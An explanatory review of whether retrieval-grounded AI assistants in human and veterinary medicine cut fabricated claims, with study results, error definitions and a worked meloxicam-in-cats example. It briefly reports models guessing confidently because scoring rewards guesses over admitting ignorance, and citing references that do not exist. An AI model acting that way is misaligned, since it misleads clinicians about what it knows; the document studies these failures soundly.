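# Grounding clinical and veterinary AI answers in retrieved evidence: effect on fabricated claims, and when models ignore or misuse their sources

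## How a retrieval-grounded assistant works and what can go wrong in an answer

In retrieval-grounded generation, usually called RAG (for retrieval-augmented generation), software searches a collection of documents, the corpus, for material relevant to a question. It passes the best-matching pieces to a language model, which writes an answer and cites them. In human and veterinary medicine, the corpus may hold treatment guidelines, drug labels, research papers or a patient's record. Developers use RAG largely because a language model on its own can produce fluent clinical statements with no source behind them, which readers cannot easily tell from sound ones.

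### Why a model needs documents

A language model learns from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which. The model's memory, which papers call parametric knowledge, is whatever it can state without a document. This memory works well for facts that many documents repeat but badly for rare facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason for the errors on rare facts.

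"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares writing with the easier job of sorting finished statements as valid or wrong. When there are many more ways to be wrong than right, a model's error rate in writing is provably at least roughly twice its error rate in sorting. Models make few spelling errors because spelling has patterns that make the sorting easy. Birthdays have no such patterns, and if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every training document was correct.

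Kalai and colleagues argue that later training, which should teach a model to admit ignorance, often teaches it to guess instead. Most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing earns a higher score on average. They asked one open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

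The maintenance dose of a drug in a species that few papers cover is much like a person's birthday, an arbitrary number that appears in only a handful of documents. A model can also replace it with a more common fact. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) explains how a model can produce a pairing that occurs often in training even when the prompt favours a rarer one.

Retrieval gives the model text that its memory lacks. Yang, Wong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine*, a review of 251 studies, that training data stop at some date and that models have no access to private patient data or a hospital's own guidelines. A search can supply this year's guideline, the local protocol and yesterday's blood results. It also gives the reader something to check. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) stress in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation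 for Medicine* that clinicians need verifiable evidence and that models can generate references that are impossible to verify. Giving readers something to check may prove the more durable benefit, because they still can't inspect a model's memory, even though it improves with each generation.

Lewis, Perez and colleagues named the method in 2020 in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They connected a text-generating model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia, split into 21 million chunks of 100 words. Their system beat models that answered without retrieval on several question-answering tests, and they could update its knowledge by replacing the Wikipedia index.

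### From question to cited answer

Most clinical systems follow the same outline:

1. The developer picks the corpus. Software cuts each document into passages, usually of a few hundred words or fewer, and builds an index of them.
2. When a question arrives, the retriever ranks the passages by how well they match it, whether by shared words, by similarity of meaning or by both.
3. The software places the top passages in the model's input, next to the question, with an instruction to answer from them and cite them. Kim and colleagues supplied 16 at a time.
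4. The model writes the answer and attaches citations to its claims.

In the last step, the model can still answer from memory, even with the retrieved passages in its input. On one of the tests that Lewis and colleagues ran, their system answered 11.8% of questions correctly when no retrieved document contained the answer. In a clinical answer, a correct sentence with a citation may therefore have come from the model's memory rather than the cited document, so whether a passage supports a claim and whether the model used that passage are separate questions.

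Clinicians can use such a system to check a guideline, look up a dose or an interaction in a drug reference, or summarize the research literature. For example, they can ask which antibiotic comes first under their hospital's sepsis protocol. They can also ask about a patient's record, for instance when a potassium level was last high. In the review by Yang and colleagues, 90 studies searched scientific literature, 68 clinical guidelines, 34 electronic health records and 31 textbooks. Of the 229 studies that reported whether their data were public or private, 184 used public data only. The research is therefore skewed toward public data, even though patients' records are the text that no model could have learned in training.

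### The meloxicam question

Suppose a veterinarian in Ireland asks an assistant whether a 14-year-old cat with chronic kidney disease can stay on meloxicam for her arthritis, and at what dose. According to her record, the cat weighs 4 kg, is well hydrated, and has kidney disease at stage 2 of 4, with no change in a year. The case is invented, but the clinical facts that follow are real.

Meloxicam is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID). Drugs of this class reduce pain by blocking the production of prostaglandins, but some prostaglandins help to keep the kidneys working. The 2024 guidelines from the American Association of Feline Practitioners and the International Society of Feline Medicine, as summarised by the former, recommend 0.1 mg/kg by mouth once, then 0.01 to 0.05 mg/kg a day, at the lowest dose that works. Cats with stable kidney disease may have the drug after individual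 assessment, and all cats on long-term treatment should have laboratory tests at least every six months. According to dvm360's *Guidelines for the use of NSAIDs to treat chronic pain in cats* (2024), stage 4 or unstable kidney disease is an absolute contraindication, while stable disease at stages 1 to 3 calls for caution, as does an age over 15.

By contrast, the European Medicines Agency's product information for Metacam, a brand of meloxicam, lists the oral suspension for chronic musculoskeletal pain in cats, at 0.1 mg/kg on the first day and 0.05 mg/kg a day after that. It rules out use in cats with impaired kidney function, with no exception for mild or stable disease, and warns that the drug's safety margin in cats is narrow.

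The American label is stricter still. Boehringer Ingelheim's *Package Insert for Cats* permits one injection of 0.3 mg/kg before surgery and no meloxicam afterwards, and it excludes cats with existing kidney dysfunction. Its boxed warning links repeated use to acute kidney failure and death. The FDA's *Information About the Boxed Warning on Meloxicam Labels* adds that no oral meloxicam is approved for cats in the US, although vets may legally prescribe it off-label in some circumstances.

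Research reviews don't fully settle whether long-term meloxicam is safe for cats with chronic kidney disease. *Understanding the Progression of Chronic Kidney Disease in Cats* (2026) describes long-term treatment at a median of 0.02 mg/kg a day as safe for aged cats with stable disease. *Drug-Dosing Adjustment in Dogs and Cats with Chronic Kidney Disease* (2022) is more cautious, citing a study in which low-dose meloxicam did not worsen the usual measures of kidney function but increased the protein in the cats' urine, a sign of kidney damage.

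A good answer for this cat would therefore cover both the feline guidelines and the European label. The guidelines allow cautious treatment at the lowest effective dose, with monitoring. The label contraindicates it, so the vet would be prescribing against the label, and the owner should be told. If an assistant's search finds only one of these documents, its answer can be fluent and properly cited but seriously one-sided.

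### False, unsupported, fabricated, missing

A false claim is wrong about the world, whatever the sources contain. An unsupported claim is one that the supplied or cited passages don't back, though it may well be true. A claim in an answer about the cat can be false, unsupported, both, or neither. The four claims below are invented, but the documents are real.

| | The cited passage backs the claim | The cited passage does not back the claim |
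|---|---|---|
| **True** | "For chronic musculoskeletal pain, the labelled dose in cats is 0.1 mg/kg on day one, then 0.05 mg/kg daily." Cites the European label, which gives those doses. | "Feline guidelines recommend laboratory tests at least every six months." Cites the European label, which mentions only monitoring at regular intervals. |
| **False** | "Oral meloxicam is not approved for cats." Cites the FDA page, though the vet is in Ireland, where the cat suspension has approval. | "The daily maintenance dose for cats is 0.1 mg/kg." Cites the AAFP summary, which gives at most 0.05. The higher figure is the European maintenance dose for dogs. |

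A false claim is hard to catch when the retrieved passage supports it. The FDA page includes the sentence "Oral meloxicam products are not approved for cats at all", but the words "in the United States" are at the end of the previous sentence. If the software splits the page between the two sentences, the model gets a passage that supports the unqualified claim word for word, and checking the claim against that passage won't reveal the error.

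The true claim with the wrong citation does a different kind of harm, because a vet who opens the European label to confirm the six-month interval won't find it there and may reject sound advice or stop checking citations.

Retrieval gives a model real documents to cite, but it does not completely prevent fabricated references, which are citations to documents that do not exist. Kim and colleagues tested two models from 2024, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, on 200 medical questions with retrieved passages in their input. About 11% of GPT-4o's references and 35% of Llama's matched no passage that the search had returned. The team tried to trace these unmatched references for a subset of the questions and could not verify that 13% of GPT-4o's and 77% of Llama's existed.

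An omission is information that an answer needs but lacks. It is easy to miss because there is no sentence to check. At 0.05 mg/kg, the invented cat needs 0.2 mg a day, which is 0.4 ml of the 0.5 mg/ml Metacam suspension for cats. "Give 0.4 ml once a day" is correct for that bottle. Metacam also comes as a 1.5 mg/ml suspension for dogs, and 0.4 ml of that contains three times the dose, so an answer that leaves out the strength could hurt the cat even if every statement in it is true.

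To catch omissions, Kim and colleagues listed the individual facts that an adequate answer to each question must include. The lists contained 1,924 of these must-have statements for the 200 questions, nearly ten per question. Medical experts scored completeness against the lists, separately from whether each statement in the answer was factual. Few studies check completeness this way, and without such a list an assistant can improve its score just by writing less.

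### What a "hallucination rate" counts

Most studies report a rate of "hallucination", but they use the word for different mixtures of these errors. An answer about the cat might contain ten claims: six true and supported, two true but unsupported, one false but supported, and one both false and unsupported. A study that counts false claims will report a rate of 20% for this answer. One that counts unsupported claims will report 30%, and one that counts either kind will report 40%. A study that fails the whole answer for a single bad claim will report 100%.

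Studies disagree about what counts as a hallucination. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) notes that medical studies have mostly counted either factual errors or content that a reference answer or source document does not support. It adds that neither count reflects how dangerous an error is, so a wrong instruction to keep giving a drug counts the same as a harmless slip. Dividing hallucinations into subtypes doesn't help much, because researchers define the subtypes differently too. In *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), which concerns clinical notes, an "extrinsic" hallucination is anything the source does not contain, even if it is true. Kalai and colleagues use the same word for statements that contradict the training data or external reality, so a true addition would not be an error under their definition.

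Some definitions of hallucination include omissions, while others do not. Basu and Huynh (2026), in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, describe MediHall, a scoring scheme that counts both leaving out a disease and inventing one as catastrophic hallucinations. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) found that only 35% of recent papers on hallucination define it as a confident wrong answer. It also re-tested 14 hallucination methods on two models and found that they mostly picked up expressed uncertainty, which they scored higher than actual errors. This scoring is nearly backwards for clinical use, where declining to answer is often the safest thing an assistant can do.

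The choice of measure can also change how far apart two systems look. *HalluCXR* (2026) used two measures to score models that interpret chest X-rays. Keyword matching found hallucinations in 62% of outputs from the best model, BiomedCLIP, and 82% from the worst, Qwen2-VL. The second measure counted only outputs with an error that another AI model judged serious enough to affect care. On that measure, the rates were 36% for BiomedCLIP and 80% for Qwen2-VL, so the gap grew from 20 percentage points to 44.

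All this makes it hard to combine results across studies. Basu and Huynh collected 44 studies on reducing hallucination in healthcare, 18 of which involved retrieval, and found their designs, outcomes and metrics too varied for a meta-analysis.

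## Whether retrieval reduces fabricated claims in human medicine

In most published tests, a model that can search relevant documents makes fewer errors than the same model answering from memory, but the size of the reduction is much less clear. Errors fell by about 90% in one test and about 30% in another, and a few tests found no benefit or even harm. Basu and Huynh report that hallucinations fell by 30–50%. They took this range from individual studies that used different definitions, and they rated only 11 of their 44 studies as high quality.

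The best evidence comes from matched comparisons, in which the same model answers the same questions with and without retrieval. *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation–Based Large Language Model* (Hou, Gubili and colleagues, 2026) instead compared an assistant that searches a cancer centre's database of herbs and supplements with nine general-purpose models. The assistant answered correctly in 24 of 26 cases and the best general-purpose model in 16, though the assistant's answers were no more complete than those of the best general-purpose models. The database probably helped a lot, but a comparison between different systems can't separate its effect from that of the model.

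### One guideline, five models

Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) ran a matched comparison in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*. They wrote 50 questions about the 156-page German guideline for cancer of the oral cavity. Most asked for a specific fact or the strength of a recommendation, and 11 asked for a clinical decision or described a case. Two reviewers took the correct answers from the guideline.

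Five models then answered every question twice, once from memory and once with five passages that a retriever had picked from the guideline. An automated judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, compared each answer with the correct one. Its input did not show which model had written the answer or whether that model had received the passages. The judge flagged an answer as hallucinated if any claim in it contradicted the correct answer or established knowledge, or if the answer contained made-up specifics.

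The judge flagged 106 of the 250 answers (42%) without the guideline and 10 (4%) with it. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.64 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.80).

| Model | Hallucinated answers, from memory | Hallucinated answers, with guideline | Accuracy, from memory | Accuracy, with guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64% | 4% | 3.52 | 4.38 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 6% | 3.62 | 4.34 |
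| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36% | 4% | 3.40 | 4.34 |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 4% | 4.18 | 4.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 2% | 4.08 | 4.44 |

Hallucinations fell sharply in all five models. Accuracy rose mainly in the three that started lowest, while the gains for GPT-5 and DeepSeek were small enough to be due to chance. The scale may explain part of this pattern, since a model that already scores 4.18 out of 5 has little room to improve.

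The pattern was also less clear when the team added 25 questions on the same guideline. On these, DeepSeek and Mistral each gained 1.24 points, and even GPT-5 gained 0.64. The fall in hallucinations was more consistent, from 32% to 1% on the added questions and from 40% to 4% in a pilot with 20 questions on a second guideline, about jaw necrosis linked to drugs that slow bone loss.

Vollmer and colleagues also gave DeepSeek the correct section of the guideline, with no search. Its accuracy rose to 4.96 and the judge flagged no hallucinations. This test covered only one model and one guideline, but it suggests that better search would remove much of the remaining error.

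### Why the experts' scores carry little weight

In the study's first stage, in late 2025, three specialists in oral and maxillofacial surgery scored 900 answers from six systems without being told which system wrote each one. A custom version of GPT that could search the guideline cited it in 89.3% of its answers, while the four models with no access to any documents did so in 6.0% to 25.3%, so hiding the names did little to conceal which system was which.

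For a second round of scoring, which covered the matched comparison, the team used software to strip the citations from every answer. Raters then guessed whether the model had used the guideline for each answer, and got 98.5% of 1,498 guesses right. The team suspects that answers written from the guideline are recognisably more complete and specific, whatever their formatting.

A rater who can recognise the retrieval answers and expects them to be better may score them higher for that reason alone. The custom GPT's average accuracy score rose from 3.80 in the first round to 4.78 in the second, which is consistent with this bias. The three raters agreed closely with one another, but this does not rule out bias, because raters who share an expectation will also agree.

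Vollmer and colleagues therefore ranked their evidence by how little it depended on anyone's judgement. They put the retrieval logs first, because software can calculate two results directly from them. The five passages included 92% of the reference sections, and citation groundedness, which measures whether citations point to text in those passages, rose from 0% to between 51% and 89%, depending on the model. They ranked the judge's yes-or-no hallucination flag second and used the judge's accuracy scores and the human ratings only as supporting evidence.

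This ranking is sensible, but the logs show only that the search worked and that readers can trace many of the citations, not that false claims became rarer. A model with no passages scores zero on groundedness by definition, as the team acknowledges. The fall from 42% to 4% depends on the judge, which the team had validated against the same raters whose blinding had failed. The judge read the same citation-free text from which the raters had identified the retrieval answers, so it may have responded to the same cues.

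There are still good reasons to believe the direction of the result. The judge compared answers with a written correct answer, which leaves less room for personal preference than a score out of five. Automated judges tend to favour long answers, but retrieval cut the average length from 484 words to 264, so that bias would work against retrieval. Shorter answers have less room for error, but after adjustment for length the odds of a hallucination were still about 94% lower with retrieval. The human ratings, though limited as evidence, show almost the same gain in accuracy as the judge's (0.61 points).

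The size of the effect is less certain. In the first round, the raters found hallucinations in 1.3% of Mistral's answers from memory, while the judge later found them in 36% under a very similar definition. The raters also became much stricter in the second round, flagging 16.5% of answers overall, even though more than half came from systems with the guideline. From the first-round figures alone, retrieval would have seemed not to help, because the raters flagged 7.3% of the custom GPT's answers, a higher share than for three of the four models working from memory.

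### Other matched comparisons

Smaller studies mostly found effects in the same direction. Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, asked GPT-4o-mini 85 questions about two German guidelines, on stroke and on narrowed carotid arteries. With retrieval, two specialists rated 57.6% of its answers correct, up from 20.0% without it, but many were still inaccurate or wrong. The best model in the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 10.6% of the questions wrongly even with retrieval.

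*Optimizing Medical Question-Answering Systems* (2025) reports a similar check on an older model, a version of LLaMA 2 with extra medical training. Two medical professionals reviewed 100 sampled question-and-answer pairs and found far fewer factual errors with retrieval, although only 42% of the answers gave a clear source.

Exam questions are a cleaner test because someone other than the researchers has usually set the correct answers. Perkins, Anderson and Spies (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented generation salvages poor performance from large language models*, took 70 multiple-choice questions in clinical microbiology from a self-assessment book and let two models search a different book, a standard reference manual. In *Feasibility of retrieval-augmented generation for large language models with Japanese input*, GPT-4o took three Japanese certification exams in radiotherapy and radiology,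 and did better on all three with a database of 32 textbooks and guidelines than without it.

*Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* (Prabha, Collaco and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 150 questions like those patients ask after surgery. Three clinicians rated the answers.

The table gives the results as error rates, so a rise from 77.0% to 84.6% correct appears as a fall from 23.0% to 15.4% wrong.

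| Comparison | Model | Errors from memory | Errors with retrieval | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vollmer and colleagues, hallucinated answers | Five models | 42% | 4% | 91% |
| Perkins and colleagues, wrong exam answers | Claude 3 Sonnet | 41.4% | 7.1% | 83% |
| Prabha and colleagues, inaccurate answers | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.0% | 8.7% | 73% |
| Perkins and colleagues, wrong exam answers | GPT-4 | 28.6% | 10.0% | 65% |
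| *Optimizing Medical Question-Answering Systems*, factual errors | Fine-tuned LLaMA 2 | 35% | 14% | 60% |
| Vach and colleagues, answers rated wrong | GPT-4o-mini | 32.9% | 15.3% | 54% |
| Japanese medical physicist exam, wrong answers | GPT-4o | 23.0% | 15.4% | 33% |
| Japanese radiologist exam, wrong answers | GPT-4o | 25.1% | 17.9% | 29% |

A model can get an exam question wrong through bad luck or bad reasoning without fabricating anything. But Perkins and colleagues noticed that the models' explanations for their wrong answers included made-up facts, such as the claim that the bacterium *Coxiella burnetii* tests positive for urease, and were worded as confidently as the explanations for correct answers.

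### When retrieval doesn't help

Two studies of narrow clinical tasks reached opposite results. In *Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation*, Wada, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) tested a model on questions about contrast media, the substances that make blood vessels and organs show up on scans. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* that the model hallucinated in a noticeable share of cases without retrieval and in none with it.

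Rewthamrongsris and colleagues, in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*, asked three commercial models about antibiotics for preventing endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining. Yuan and colleagues report that retrieval left one model's accuracy roughly unchanged and lowered that of the other two.

Differences between the models may explain much of this contrast. Wada and colleagues used Llama 3.2 11B, a small model that a hospital can run on its own computers, as *Open-source offline-deployable retrieval-augmented large language model for assisting pancreatic cancer staging* notes. A small model lacks much information that retrieved documents can supply. The rules on endocarditis prophylaxis are short and widely published, so a large commercial model may already have learned them in training, and extra passages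 can then do little except distract it. This explanation is a guess, because the two studies differ in many other ways, but it fits the small accuracy gains of GPT-5 and DeepSeek on the first set of oral cancer questions.

Even a true and relevant passage can turn a right answer into a wrong one. In the microbiology test, both models answered three questions correctly from memory but incorrectly with the manual. One concerned a blood test that was positive for IgM antibodies against the parasite *Toxoplasma* but negative for IgG. From memory, both models correctly called the result a false positive. With the manual, they retrieved a true statement that IgM appears before IgG and interpreted the result as early infection. Their answers did not account for IgG also appearing fairly early in *Toxoplasma* infection. Perkins and colleagues thought the models' new answer to another of the three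 questions, about testing for *Helicobacter pylori*, was arguably justified.

Some models also handle the extra text badly. In *Dissecting Neuro-Symbolic Quality Assurance for Synthetic Oncology Data Generation* (2026), three models wrote artificial cancer records in a fixed format. Retrieval improved one model's records, made no measurable difference to another's, and caused the third to stop producing usable output. Writing records differs from answering questions, but many clinical tools also need output in a fixed format. Experts who checked answers for Kim and colleagues also found lower factuality with conventional retrieval than without it.

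### Why the results disagree

Results depend heavily on where the correct answers come from. Vollmer and colleagues took theirs from the guideline that the models then searched, and they acknowledge that it is unsurprising when a model does better on a guideline it can read. Prabha and colleagues also used the same patient leaflets and discharge instructions for both their answer key and their corpus. Tests like these are useful for measuring whether a system can find and repeat what a document says, but they don't measure whether the document is the right one.

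Suppose a developer writes test questions from the European label for meloxicam and gives the assistant only that label to search. For the cat with kidney disease, an assistant that rules the drug out would get full marks, even though the feline guidelines allow cautious use in such a cat. Adding the guidelines to the corpus would make the assistant more useful but might well lower its score.

Searching a single guideline is also easier than searching the medical literature, because every passage is at least about the right disease. Even so, Vach and colleagues traced 40 of the 50 wrong answers from their four retrieval systems to search failures, in a corpus of only 770 passages. Results from one guideline probably overstate how well a system would perform if it had to search millions of papers.

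The two exam studies used answer keys that were independent of the retrieved sources. Retrieval removed about 30% of the errors on the Japanese exams and 65% to 83% in microbiology, so the effect can be large even with an independent key. The microbiology effect may be larger because a standard microbiology manual covers the contents of a microbiology quiz book very well.

Test cases can also overlap with the retrieval corpus by accident. Yuan and colleagues tested models that guess where in the brain a seizure starts, and gave them similar past cases with the answers attached. To see how much simple copying could achieve, they also built a program with no language model, which matched each case to the most similar past one. It scored 55.7 out of 100, but 50.4 when they kept cases with identical descriptions from appearing among both the test cases and the past cases. Retrieval combined with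 a shuffled list of brain regions clearly improved only one of the seven language models on the strictest statistical test.

A weak baseline can also inflate the measured benefit of retrieval. In the postoperative study, Gemini without retrieval received only the question, while the retrieval version also received instructions on safety and when to decline. Of the 150 test questions, 30 were unrelated to surgery and should have been declined, and 20 described emergencies. All 50 also appeared word for word in the data the team used to tune its systems. On the ordinary clinical questions, retrieval alone did not beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin. The rise in accuracy from 68% to 91.3% may therefore be due more to the instructions than to the documents.

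The studies also used older models. GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Sonnet and LLaMA 2 are far behind the best models of late 2026, and even GPT-5 is no longer close to them. Newer models should make fewer errors on well-known facts, which leaves fewer for retrieval to correct, and Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy benefit may shrink for this reason. The benefit should last longer for questions about private protocols and patients' records, but few of the studies test those.

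Counting unsupported claims rather than false ones causes a problem in matched comparisons of a model with and without retrieval, because a model answering from memory has no passages to support its claims. Researchers can count all of those claims as unsupported, which makes retrieval look very effective, leave the model out of the comparison, or check its claims against documents it never received. Two studies of the same system could therefore disagree about how much retrieval helped, even if neither made a mistake.

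Checkers can disagree even when the definition is fixed. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), two independent automated checkers judged claims about heart disease against European guidelines and agreed on 74.2% of them. After correcting for chance, that is only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.505, where 1 is perfect). Disagreement this large could hide or exaggerate a modest effect of retrieval.

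### What most studies leave out

Few studies test the parts of a system separately, which makes much of this harder to sort out. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reviewed 157 healthcare studies published or posted between January 2024 and May 2026 and tallied what each one measured.

| What the study did | Studies, out of 157 |
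|---|---|
| Tested the retriever separately from the final answer | 47 (29.9%) |
| Checked whether the retrieved evidence supported the answer | 41 (26.1%) |
| Checked whether citations were real, accurate and supportive | 12 (7.6%) |
| Tested how the system handled conflicting evidence | 9 (5.7%) |
| Included a formal measure of safety | 45 (28.7%) |

Almost three-quarters of the studies never checked whether the evidence supported the answer, even though that support is the main reason for using retrieval in medicine. The lack of separate tests for the retriever is nearly as serious, because when a study measures only the final answer, an improvement may come from a better prompt or a tidier answer format rather than from the retrieved passages, as the postoperative study illustrates.

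The scoring is often hard to trust. Of the 94 studies that used human raters, only 26 reported how well the raters agreed. Forty-one studies, including some of those 94, used a language model as the judge, and only 15 of the 41 described any step to control its biases. The oral cancer benchmark is far above average by these standards, and its problems came to light because the team looked for them. Most teams that used human raters probably never checked whether the raters could tell which answers came from retrieval.

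Zhang, Phan and colleagues (2026) tested a medical question-answering assistant in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering on a Heart Failure Dataset*, but they did not count false claims. They had GPT-3.5 write questions and answers from the pages of a patient-education website, and members of the team reviewed them. The assistant then searched the same website, and they scored its answers by how closely the text matched the expected answers. When they added a step to refine the answers, one of these scores fell by 13% and another rose by 24%, but neither score measures whether an answer contains a dangerous mistake.

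The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of testing in clinical practice. In the review, 140 of the 157 studies were entirely offline and used prepared questions. Only 17 had people use the system in something like a real workflow, three covered actual deployment, and two were prospective clinical studies. Clinicians ask vaguer questions than researchers do, often in a hurry and with many of the relevant facts missing, and there is almost no evidence yet on how many errors retrieval prevents under those conditions.

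## What has been measured in veterinary tools

The review of evaluation methods in human healthcare covered 157 studies, but only a handful of veterinary studies test retrieval. The three most informative compare a model with and without retrieval on pet owners' questions, poultry law and goat farming. Retrieval helped a great deal on poultry law and goat farming but hardly helped on pet owners' questions, the test closest to clinical practice.

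### What differs from human medicine

Unlike a search system for human medicine, a veterinary one has to find passages about the right species, because doses often don't carry over from one animal to another, even after adjustment for weight. For example, the European maintenance dose of meloxicam per kilogram is twice as high for dogs as for cats. Plumb's (2026), a publisher of veterinary drug references, asked ChatGPT for doses of two sedatives in a ferret. For dexmedetomidine, ChatGPT gave 5–20 µg/kg, where Plumb's recommends 40–100. For ketamine, it gave 5–10 mg/kg, where Plumb's recommends 3. Plumb's sells a competing product and chose its own examples, so this doesn't show how often ChatGPT gets doses wrong. But a retriever could easily make a similar mistake, because a passage about dexmedetomidine in dogs closely resembles a question about dexmedetomidine in ferrets.

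Many animals also have no approved drug for their condition, so vets often prescribe one approved for another species or for people. The drug's label gives no dose for that use, and often no guideline does either. *Toward smart health monitoring*, a review of disease diagnosis in livestock and poultry, says the main obstacles for language models include limited data and the overlap of symptoms between species.

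Animals can't describe their symptoms. Their owners report what they noticed, sometimes with a wrong explanation, which can mislead a search based on their words. Veterinary records also commonly lack standard diagnostic codes (Wulcan, Jacques and colleagues, 2025, *Classification performance and reproducibility of GPT-4 omni for information extraction*), so software has to work from free text.

### Pet owners' questions

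The most thorough test is *PETQA* (Kim, Ham and colleagues, 2026). It uses questions about dogs and cats from Naver Knowledge iN, a South Korean website where verified vets can answer the public. Each question came with a vet's answer that the owner had marked as helpful. The test set has 2,000 text-only questions and 2,000 with an image. Of the text-only questions, 1,672 are about dogs and 328 about cats, and 1,231 ask for a diagnosis.

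Eighteen models answered the text questions, and the 11 that can read images also answered the image questions. Each model answered first from memory and then with six passages from an English-language reference book that vets commonly use. The team could not name the book for legal reasons. In the prompt, the team told the models to use the passages if they were relevant and otherwise ignore them.

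An automated judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, broke each model's answer and the vet's answer into individual facts. The factuality score, from 0 to 1, combines the share of the model's facts that the vet's answer supports with the share of the vet's facts that the model covered. A second judge, GPT-4o, rated helpfulness from 1 to 5 without seeing the vet's answer. The average changes below come from the team's figures for each model.

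| Score | Models that improved with retrieval | Average change | Largest gain | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality, text questions | 12 of 18 | +0.001 | +0.021 (Gemma-2-27B) | −0.018 (MedGemma-27B-Text) |
| Factuality, image questions | 8 of 11 | +0.004 | +0.018 (Qwen3-VL-8B) | −0.033 (Gemma-3-12B) |
| Helpfulness, text questions | 8 of 18 | −0.04 | +0.349 (A.X-4.0-Light) | −0.561 (Gemma-2-9B) |
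| Helpfulness, image questions | 8 of 11 | +0.09 | +0.384 (Qwen3-VL-8B) | −0.223 (Gemma-3-12B) |

Factuality rose for most models, but the changes were tiny. GPT-4.1 scored highest on text questions both from memory (0.569) and with the book (0.571). Helpfulness on text questions fell for ten of the 18 models.

This result doesn't prove that retrieval failed to reduce false claims, because the factuality score measures agreement with one vet's short answer. A true and useful statement that the vet left out counts against the model as much as a false one, and a reference book supplies many such true statements. A measure that weights errors by risk, as *VetScore* (2026) does for veterinary answers with citations, would be more informative.

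A veterinary expert reviewed a sample of 100 of the vets' answers and judged 85 correct. When the team rescored the models using only the correct answers, their ranking barely changed. This supports the finding about which model is best, but it is much weaker evidence that a difference of 0.01 between two versions of the same model is real. The judges' scores add more noise because they correlated only weakly with human ratings, at about 0.41 for factuality and 0.23 for helpfulness.

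Even so, part of the large contrast with the German cancer guideline results is probably real. Vollmer and colleagues took their correct answers from the document that the models searched, whereas the veterinary answers came from vets who had never been asked to follow the book. Many of the veterinary questions also called for a diagnosis from a few lines of text, which a reference book can't settle. The search may also have worked less well because the questions were in Korean and the book was in English. Kim, Ham and colleagues didn't score the retriever separately, so it is hard to tell which of these factors mattered most. They also tested models from 2025 or earlier, mostly with reasoning switched off, and today's models might use the same passages better.

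### One diagnosis corrected, one spoiled

The team describes two cases in detail, both with Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small open model. In the first, an owner had put a nappy on a dog that seemed to be in heat, and posted a photograph of the discharge. Without retrieval, the model took it for normal bleeding. The vet thought it was probably pyometra, an infection that fills the uterus with pus and can be fatal. When the model was given retrieved passages that list pyometra among the causes of vaginal discharge, it named pyometra as a possibility and recommended a visit to a vet.

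That is an improvement, but the answer was only partly corrected. The model still described the discharge as blood, and it mentioned pyometra alongside milder conditions without indicating any urgency.

In the second case, the owner of a three-year-old Chihuahua asked about a pimple-like bump on the back of the dog's neck. Without retrieval, Gemma-3-12B suggested a skin tumour, as the vet had. The search then returned a passage about salivary gland cysts, which the book lists under structures of the throat and neck. Given this passage, the model suggested a salivary cyst instead, despite an instruction to ignore irrelevant passages. According to the team, words shared by the passage and the question outweighed the photograph. The model also had the largest fall in factuality on image questions, so this may not be an isolated error.

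### Poultry law and goats

Retrieval works much better when the answer is in a specific document whose contents the model hasn't learned. *Integrating RAG for Smarter Animal Certification Platforms* (2025) describes an assistant for the system that certifies poultry farms in the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul. Its corpus contained two federal regulations and reports on the farms' own disease tests. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, had to classify each of 100 certification requests by whether it met the rules.

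An expert rated 12 of the answers fully correct without retrieval and 55 with it. With retrieval, another 20 were partly correct and 25 were wrong. The team attributed 15 of the wrong answers to the search and the other 10 to the model's failure to combine several legal passages.

The 12% figure is a weak baseline because, without retrieval, the model had neither the law nor the farm's file, and nobody could check compliance without them. The 55% figure is more useful, but it doesn't support the paper's claim that analysts can fully trust the output for over half of the queries, because an analyst doesn't know in advance which queries those are.

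One of the errors was in an answer to a question about testing 12-week-old breeder hens for *Mycoplasma*, a group of bacteria. The regulation requires at least 300 samples for one species of the bacteria and 100 for another. The search missed that clause and returned a general one about monitoring flock health, and the model answered that the guideline gave no specific numbers. An inspector who checked the answer against the retrieved passage would not have caught the error.

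Han, Liu and Norton (2025), in *Towards an AI-based knowledge assistant for goat farmers based on Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, report even larger gains. They gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, a corpus of 125 expert-written articles, which included 56 tables and five decision trees for diagnosing disease. On 86 questions from goat health specialists, accuracy rose from 10.9% without retrieval to 69.7% with plain retrieval and 84.2% with the full system, which also turned the tables and trees into sentences and could search the web. These figures are averages over five topics of very unequal size. Weighting every question equally gives roughly 8%, 78% and 88%.

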